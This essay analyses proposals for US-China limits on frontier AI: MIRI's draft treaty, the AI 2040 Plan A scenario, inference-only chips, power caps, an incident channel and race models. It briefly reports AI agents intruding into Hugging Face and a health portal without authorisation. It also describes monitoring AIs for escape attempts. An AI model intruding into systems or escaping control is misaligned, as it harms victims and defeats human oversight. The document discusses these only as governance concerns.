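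MIRI acknowledges that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo useful AI, and inspections might leak secrets. It believes the agreement would work if governments adopted it now, but worries that new ways of building AI could weaken it. Reasoning models are an early sign of this, because they use extra compute while answering a question, which a limit on training does not cover. MIRI also says that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement, and therefore suggests reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

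### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. The project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario covers each year up to 2040 and recommends a course called Plan A, but it doesn't predict that anyone will follow it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and the plan assumes enormous economic growth during the slowdown.

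Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains most of the steps. Its writer contributed to the scenario but is not listed as a co-author. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives some of the dates.

1. In 2029 the two governments agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, and factories may send them only to licensed customers.
2. They find the chips that already exist, using sales records and the size and electricity use of data centres. They move these chips to licensed sites that the other country can audit. The authors expect to find 98.5 percent of them.
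3. In the early 2030s companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models at these sites. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both countries raise it at the same time and by the same amount.
4. In 2035 they pause at models as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside secured data centres, while people and other AIs watch for attempts to escape.
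5. Around 2040, if they are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few things such as the use of nuclear weapons. Development of superintelligence then restarts.

Other countries would join as observers with little real voting power, in exchange for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would have reason to sign because it is behind and would prefer a tie to losing. The United States would be giving up its lead, so an American president would have to consider the race more dangerous than a tie.

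The date of the restart is partly a storytelling choice, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the aligned AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should let them wait. Waiting that long might be safe once AIs guarded the nuclear weapons, but that is a lot to ask of two governments that would not trust each other with a data centre.

Plan A recommends moving as fast as safety allows, on the grounds that the agreement will probably decay. Treaties collapse, and the country hiding the missing 1.5 percent of chips could eventually use them to gain a decisive advantage, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and methods could also let someone train a dangerous model on the sort of hardware a university owns. MIRI is more afraid of ending a halt too soon. Plan A includes an indefinite halt as an alternative, called Plan S, and one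 co-author wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that it might even be better than Plan A.

Its authors think Plan A is unlikely, individually putting its chances at between 3 and 15 percent, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. They consider an all-out race most likely, at 25 to 50 percent, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. These numbers may be out of date, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

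Even if both countries signed the deal, it might not last. Friedman reports that Plan A gives the agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The plan needs it to work for about eleven, from 2029 to 2040, so by that estimate the agreement has roughly even odds of lasting long enough.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a different method, which would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training.

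Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights. Some inference-only chips could have an approved model's weights built into their circuits, so those weights could not be changed. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that this would block recursive self-improvement through training new models, because an AI trying to train its successor would face the same obstacle as a person.

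Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Holliday describe the process in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published by Mint. Governments would first count the existing training chips and make sure that nobody was using them for training. They would then phase them out as model-specific chips, which have a single model built in, became available. A few international research centres could keep some training chips for declared scientific work. Model-specific chips already exist but sell poorly because new models soon replace the built-in ones. A pause would remove that problem, giving the chip industry a reason to cooperate.

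The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused. The pause would last about ten years, or longer if training efficiency improved slowly enough. That is an estimate of how long the limit could work, whereas MIRI's conditions test whether AI has become safe enough to continue.

The statistician Fithian argues that cheating on an agreement would matter only on an enormous scale. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. He thinks an effort of that size would be extremely hard to hide.

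The technology is less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that some of today's inference chips could probably be converted to training without much effort, so designers would have to make future ones bad at training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that developers can get frontier-level results from a smaller model by giving it more compute when it runs, for example by having it reason for longer or try many answers. Abilities could therefore keep rising during a training pause that allowed unlimited inference, though probably less than if companies could also train new models.

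The paper lists other weaknesses in its own proposal. Leaders might lack the patience to keep cooperating, an incomplete count of old chips could undermine the pause, and the companies whose models ended up in the chips could become privileged monopolies. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

### A cap on electricity

The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes something much simpler, a limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of computing capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably. Data centres that use a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more to serve their own people.

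The post also makes an economic argument for a joint limit. Businesses are years away from using everything that current models can do, but each lab keeps spending because the others do. A limit would let revenue catch up with spending. The post predicts that the stock market will fall and argues that a managed fall now would be better than a worse one later.

Under the cap, companies could still move compute in their existing data centres from serving customers to training, and replace old chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity. The cap's effect on the two countries would also depend on its level. If neither built anything more, American laboratories would keep most of their present advantage in compute, which the Institute for Progress estimates at about 16 to one. If both could add the same amount, China would narrow the gap.

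| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A | Inference-only chips | Power cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large training runs, groups of chips and some research | All AI chips and the capability of new models | Production of chips that can train models | New data centres |
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval from 10²² | A shared ceiling that rises, then stops at the level of top human experts | Practical ability to train frontier models | A number of gigawatts, still to be negotiated |
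| Duration | Until the danger has passed, perhaps decades | 2029 to about 2040, with a pause from 2035 | About ten years, possibly more | No fixed period |
| Parties | US and China, then as many countries as possible | US and China, with others as observers | US and China, and preferably others | US and China, with others invited |
| Political assumption | Both governments come to fear superintelligence more than each other | A wise American government, and a China that prefers a tie to losing | Both want to pause if the other does | Leaders see a slowdown as popular and good for business |
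| Technical assumption | Governments can find the chips and stop the research | Inspectors can find nearly all chips, and AIs can help solve alignment | Engineers can make chips that resist conversion to training | Progress depends on building much more capacity |

### Cheating, and agreements that favour one side

A dishonest government could sign an agreement, keep building in secret and gain a lead while the other country stood still. All three detailed proposals assume that the signatories will not trust each other. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which countries voluntarily declare their chips, because each country would assume that the other was hiding some. Plan A assumes that each side will hide as much as it can, and bases its deadline of about a decade on that assumption. The inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes could start work without waiting for new technology.

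However, hidden chips would become more useful over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even if it starts just as far behind. An agreement that was safe when signed in 2029 might therefore be unsafe by 2034.

Even an agreement that both sides honour could favour one of them. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of slowing or pausing frontier research, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes the timing, and a Chinese reader could easily conclude that the leader wanted to stop the race while it was winning. A freeze would keep the United States in front, whereas the shared ceiling in Plan A would end its lead. Supporters of limits need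 each government to fear the race enough to accept one of these results, or they need to find a formula between the two.

### Research without large data centres

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check ideas. A researcher with a modest computer might discover a much more efficient way to train AI, and a limit on large data centres would then prevent little. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this objection to Plan A and called for criminal penalties for spreading certain discoveries, as there are for military secrets. Defenders of the plan replied that it does include serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. They also thought that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

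Secrecy could also cause trouble between the governments. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, and the laboratories kept their discoveries secret, both governments would learn of any way to build superintelligence with little hardware. Each could then use it without the other finding out. Publishing the discovery would give it to everyone. Because neither choice is safe, MIRI wants to stop the research before anyone makes such a discovery.

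Limiting compute would also slow research to the extent that new ideas depend on large experiments. One participant in the discussion guessed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on them. Another proposed putting most of the effort into restricting the supply of compute and leaving researchers alone, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. These are guesses by well-informed people who offered no measurements.

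### Who would hold the power

Any of these agreements would give governments new powers to track chips and monitor data centres, and under MIRI's draft they would also watch individual scientists. Opponents of a pause fear that a body strong enough to enforce one worldwide could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Countries outside the two superpowers have a more immediate objection, since Plan A would leave the most important decisions about AI to Washington and Beijing.

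Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power far more than an agreement would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They propose that the new powers be limited to narrow purposes, exercised transparently and shared among several countries. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

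Their comparison works best for readers who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it. Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that the makers could. If superintelligence turned out to be far off, the world would have accepted the surveillance and the delay to useful technology for little benefit. A limit that expires, like the ten-year chip pause, would shorten both, though officials might be reluctant to give up their powers when it ended.

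### Whether the political will could appear

Friedman's main complaint about Plan A is that it assumes the political change it depends on. He argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes from the start that the American government will be wise. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that Washington would leave superintelligence in private hands and thought it more likely to take over the companies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that geopolitics is removing the conditions for even a narrow slowdown that applies only to the most capable systems and includes verification.

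Supporters answer that political will can change quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments might make extraordinary efforts once AI began to transform the world, as they have in other emergencies. Holliday told Nautilus that cyber attacks on critical infrastructure could rapidly change what policymakers consider reasonable. The AI Futures Project wants a plan ready if that happens. Events in 2026 give supporters only limited encouragement. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and Amodei called for slower development, but Trump still opposed global regulation when he met Xi in Shenzhen.

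Waiting for a worse crisis would also make a pause less useful. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates how the timing of a pause affects the risk from a single laboratory. In its example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk while the laboratory waits, and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about 13 months adds more risk than it removes, because the laboratory spends the pause holding a more dangerous model. These numbers depend on the paper's assumptions, including that risk rises in proportion to the speed of development. If the analysis is roughly right, however, a crisis that could persuade both governments to stop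 might come too late for a pause to make them safer.

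## The case for small agreements, and what the two governments have agreed

A third group of analysts doubts that either government will accept binding limits soon, and does not want to wait for a crisis to change the governments' minds. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that enforceable limits are out of reach for now. In its view, Washington sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and Beijing cannot accept verification that would let outsiders see confidential model weights and training methods. This group would therefore start with what both governments already want for their own reasons.

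Neither government wants software to start a war or the other side to mistake an AI accident for an attack. Both would benefit from using the same terms for the same dangers and knowing how to test models before release. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could make room for more ambitious cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest first step is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

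Small agreements also need less trust. A government that paused AI development while its rival raced ahead could lose a decisive advantage, but it would lose almost nothing by setting up a hotline that its rival never answered.

### Talks under Biden, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

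The most specific result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", and it gave neither country a way to check the other's command systems. But the statement was clear and narrow, and both governments published consistent accounts of it. The first AI agreements under Trump were less clear.

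### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announces a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were more cautious about the new channels for consultation.

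In July, Reuters reported that an official AI dialogue was planned. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for it out of fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump, by contrast, told reporters after the September summit that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. In the same remarks, reported in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he said both that the two sides had talked about the technology at length and that they had not spent much time on it.

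The first round of the dialogue took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run those consultations, also led the AI talks. This arrangement means two senior officials discuss AI safety regularly, but it also ties the subject to a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027, so a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

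At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another round of talks by November. The White House said the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but found no major breakthroughs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the two governments may already be close to the most that their present relationship allows.

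The two accounts differ even on the name of the technology. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the wording the American side had adopted, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun continued to say "AI" in the remarks reported by Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The difference could matter if the two governments ever write a joint text, because a Chinese official might reasonably ask whether an American promise about "super intelligence" covered an ordinary targeting program.

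### The Shenzhen summit and after

In a November 10 speech to prepare for the third meeting, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he wanted to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced the understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control and preventing security risks, but its account did not mention military decisions. Xi's version is broader and vaguer, so a Chinese general could follow it without accepting the rule Bessent described. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has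 explained how it would monitor compliance or how much human participation would be enough.

The American position was not entirely clear either. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, but he spoke against global rules on the same trip. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies.

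The summit did not slow the competition. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

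UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Seoul called Xi's attendance highly likely. Trade may take up much of that meeting. Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reports that Washington was preparing new tariffs on China and other large trading partners within a week of the Shenzhen summit.

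### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published the rules of the channel, but the specialists VOA interviewed described what it would need.

The governments would first have to agree on a trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent entering websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover an intrusion like the one into the Australian health portal, in which an agent copied files and apparently harmed nobody, but Chan's probably would not. A low threshold could overwhelm the staff with minor reports, and a high one would leave out the near misses that are most useful for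 preventing disasters.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed graded "response levels" instead of fixed red lines. A red line requires governments to agree in advance on when something becomes unacceptable, and then to act drastically when a model crosses it. Levels could ease both problems. For example, if an agent probed a foreign website, the response might be a note between technical staff. A successful intrusion might lead to a call within hours, and an attack on a power grid to a call between leaders and a shutdown of the model. However, a government could always argue for the lower level.

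Companies would then have to report incidents to their own governments, since a government can pass on only what it knows. Triolo thinks both countries need domestic rules requiring this before a channel can work. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States has no general federal rule for AI incidents, though California has required large developers to report critical ones to the state since January 2026. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. Had the victim been a Chinese company, Beijing would probably have found out first, so governments need to be able to use the channel to ask urgent questions as well as send warnings.

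**Someone has to answer** and understand the message. Triolo expects each side to need technical staff to do this, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says that both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

Secrecy would limit what the two sides could tell each other, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how they protect sensitive information. A full account of an AI intrusion would include the software flaw the agent used, and a rival intelligence service could exploit that flaw if engineers had not yet repaired it. An account of the model's abilities might reveal a company's unreleased work, and a government that learned of a foreign accident by spying would not want to reveal how it found out. The first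 message could therefore be limited to which systems are affected, when the intrusion began, a statement that nobody ordered it, and what the sender is doing to stop it.

The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message. An attacker could call a deliberate operation an accident, and a few such lies would make the channel useless. The sender could earn some trust by doing something the other side can observe, such as cutting off the computers the agent is working from. Governments that set up such a line therefore need around-the-clock contact with the companies that run the models.

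### The 1963 hotline and the 1972 rules for ships

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963 because they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before. During the crisis, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline was a teleprinter link because both sides thought leaders were more likely to misunderstand each other in conversation. Leaders first used it in earnest in 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, when the American president explained his fleet's movements so that Moscow would not misread them. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose.

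It would also be harder to use. In 1967 the president knew where his ships were and had sent them himself. After an AI intrusion, the government sending the message might not know which company's agent was responsible, whether it was still active, or how many copies were running.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with this difficulty by setting rules for behaviour before an emergency. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep a safe distance, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of either navy. In 1985 John Lehman, then US Navy Secretary, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

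| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | National leaders | Naval officers and attachés | Not announced |
| Rules of behaviour | None | Detailed rules for ships and aircraft | None |
| Regular review | None, though operators test the line constantly | Annual meeting of the two navies | Possibly through the AI dialogue |
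| Who controls the thing that might go wrong | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |

The largest difference is in the bottom row. A navy can order its captains to keep their distance, but neither an American agency nor the Chinese military runs most of the AI agents that could cause an incident. An AI equivalent would have to reach companies through domestic law. That law might, for instance, require developers to keep agents they are testing away from hospitals and power grids, log what the agents do, and give them an identifying mark that a foreign victim could recognise.

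The United States and China already have agreements of both kinds, with mixed results. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who could discuss it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The lines worked both times, but Chinese leaders did not want to talk yet. Chinese officials have long worried that crisis lines make the United States feel safer operating close to China, and they may see an AI channel the same way if American companies are the ones taking the risks.

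Regular meetings of specialists have done better. The two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026, and their maritime safety officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the officers reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. Officers who know each other may be more willing to answer a call than a minister who needs political permission.

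### Trager's standards body

A channel between two governments would do nothing about careless developers elsewhere. In *Foreign Affairs* on December 3, Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed an international body to set safety standards. He now sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of development, but thinks governments could create this body within months.

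His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members must then apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving blacklisted countries. Banks that handle risky customers badly can face fines in the billions and lose access to dollar payments, so many stop doing business in those countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

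Trager's AI body would work in much the same way.

1. Members would adopt common standards by declaration. These could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation of developers, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.
2. Each country would write the standards into its own law. Since laws are public, the body could check adoption by reading them.
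3. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. It could also collect data from the companies that supply compute to frontier developers.
4. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands could refuse to ship its chip-making machines, South Korea its memory chips and Japan its materials.

The standards could change quickly after an accident. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

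The body could learn from American statutes whether OpenAI has to report incidents, but not whether it reports all of them. Data from compute providers would help it monitor large training runs, but would not necessarily reveal a dangerous experiment inside a data centre owned by a developer or an army.

Trager's proposal also depends on smaller countries being willing to confront the United States and China. Banks fear the FATF's lists mainly because they need dollars, and the United States wanted that system to work. An AI body might have to act against the United States itself. If Washington refused to adopt the standards, the Netherlands would have to stop selling machines to American chip factories, and risk losing American components, AI models and perhaps military protection. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do. That is more plausible if many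 countries act at once, since neither power could easily punish all of them.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers use access to their markets as leverage instead. According to PYMNTS's summary of their argument, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), India, Japan, Brazil, the European Union's members and others could admit AI products to their combined markets only after testing and an independent audit. This would be easier for them than cutting off chip supplies, but it would do less to restrain a developer that keeps a dangerous model for internal use, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

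### The United Nations and China's own organisation

When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo called it an "important pathway" but repeated China's position that the United Nations should have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also lists subjects Bessent thought the dialogue might take up, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

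Working through the UN suits China's interests. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to AI, and many resent American control over who may buy the best chips. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups. In July 2025 China added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) reports that the organisation now exists, with 38 member countries, and aims mainly to help developing countries build and use AI. The organisation does not set out to slow the technology down.

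The Trump administration rejects this approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A month earlier the General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. Perfil's writer, who presented the OECD's AI principles to the G20 in 2019, says the American AI safety institute has shifted its focus from safety to national security and competitiveness.

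The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN in 2024, when each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In late 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution calling for nuclear command and control systems that use AI to stay under human control, with more than a hundred votes in favour and fewer than ten against. The United States and Russia opposed it and China did not vote for it, although Biden and Xi had endorsed much the same principle in Lima a year before. Governments with nuclear weapons seem more willing to make this promise to each other than to make it at the request of countries without them.

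The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would govern AI, because no single body could handle so many problems and rivalries. This has mostly happened. The overlap lets governments cooperate where they can, but it also lets them choose the forum with the weakest requirements.

### Do small steps lead to limits?

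Supporters of small agreements often hope they will build enough trust for larger ones. In the Cold War, though, a better political relationship probably produced both the small agreements and the large ones. The hotline agreement came less than two months before the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. The two navies' agreement came a day before the first treaty limits on nuclear missiles, which negotiators had been working on since 1969.

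Small agreements can still build trust if a trustworthy government is more likely to keep them than an untrustworthy one. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would honour a serious limit. Suppose also that a trustworthy government keeps a small agreement 95 percent of the time, while an untrustworthy one keeps it 80 percent of the time because it gives up little by doing so. Each agreement that Beijing keeps then multiplies the odds that it is trustworthy by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Beijing would have to keep five such agreements before Washington reached the 70 percent confidence that restraint required in the previous section's example of shared danger.

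If an untrustworthy government would keep a more demanding agreement only 30 percent of the time, a single success would raise Washington's confidence to 76 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. When even a cheat would keep an agreement, its success is little evidence that the signatories would keep a harder one. The Shenzhen understanding is close to this case, since neither side can see whether the other is following it. Agreements to report incidents would provide better evidence, especially if a government admitted to an embarrassing accident that its rival had not yet discovered.

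Small agreements can also help in practical ways that do not depend on trust. Any limit on development would need officials who know which companies run the largest models, laws requiring those companies to report, and foreign counterparts who use the same definitions. An incident channel would give both governments a reason to put all three in place. Trager likewise presents his standards body as a foundation for further measures.

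The opposite worry is that a hotline will let leaders claim to have dealt with the problem. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen give this worry some support, because he presented human control of weapons as fully compatible with winning the race. However, the agreement did not satisfy Americans who want limits. Days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Public demand for limits seems to depend more on accidents and warnings from inside the industry than on diplomacy.

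Since 2023, the two governments' agreements have covered somewhat more ground, but their commitments have become little firmer. In Lima, both governments published the same promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise covered all major military actions, but it appears only in Bessent's account. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, and the new arrangements depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Incidents at Sea Agreement outlasted several leaders and years of very bad relations because the two navies ran it themselves.

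Even steady progress might be too slow. After agreeing at Woodside to talk, the two governments took 34 months to agree on an incident channel in Washington. Anthropic reported in June that the length of the tasks AI can finish alone was doubling every four months. If that pace continued, the length would grow more than 250-fold in another 34 months. That is a reason to begin with agreements that governments can put into effect within weeks, such as naming the people who will answer calls on the channel and requiring companies to call them.

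## How strongly rivalry pushes developers and governments to race

People who doubt that the United States and China can limit AI usually say that rivalry leaves them no choice. They argue that a developer that takes extra care loses to one that does not, and that a government that slows its companies hands the lead to the other country. Game theorists have studied when this is true, and several decisions that companies and governments made in 2026 help to test it.

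### A model of rival developers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

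A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also makes a disaster more likely by the same small amount whenever it does win, which happens 1/*n* of the time. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

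*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If µ/(*e* × *n*) is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e* × *n*), which rises with the hostility between teams (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*). A larger µ lowers the chance, because differences in ability then matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases.

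| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% risk of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing the rival's capability can double the danger between bitter enemies, as the last row shows, but can reduce it between milder rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. Adding teams usually increases the danger, unless each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case, a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner that took risks.

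The percentages mean little in themselves because the model has one finish line and one choice of safety level, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can change their safety decisions. But the model shows that rivalry can range from harmless to disastrous, depending on factors that people can partly influence.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the same idea to two states but allows for luck, so the state with the higher score, again capability minus safety, no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 88 percent when it is 20.

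More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply when they discover that they are close. In the main simulation, which assumes very hostile states, it is safer for both sides' capabilities to be known than secret up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above that.

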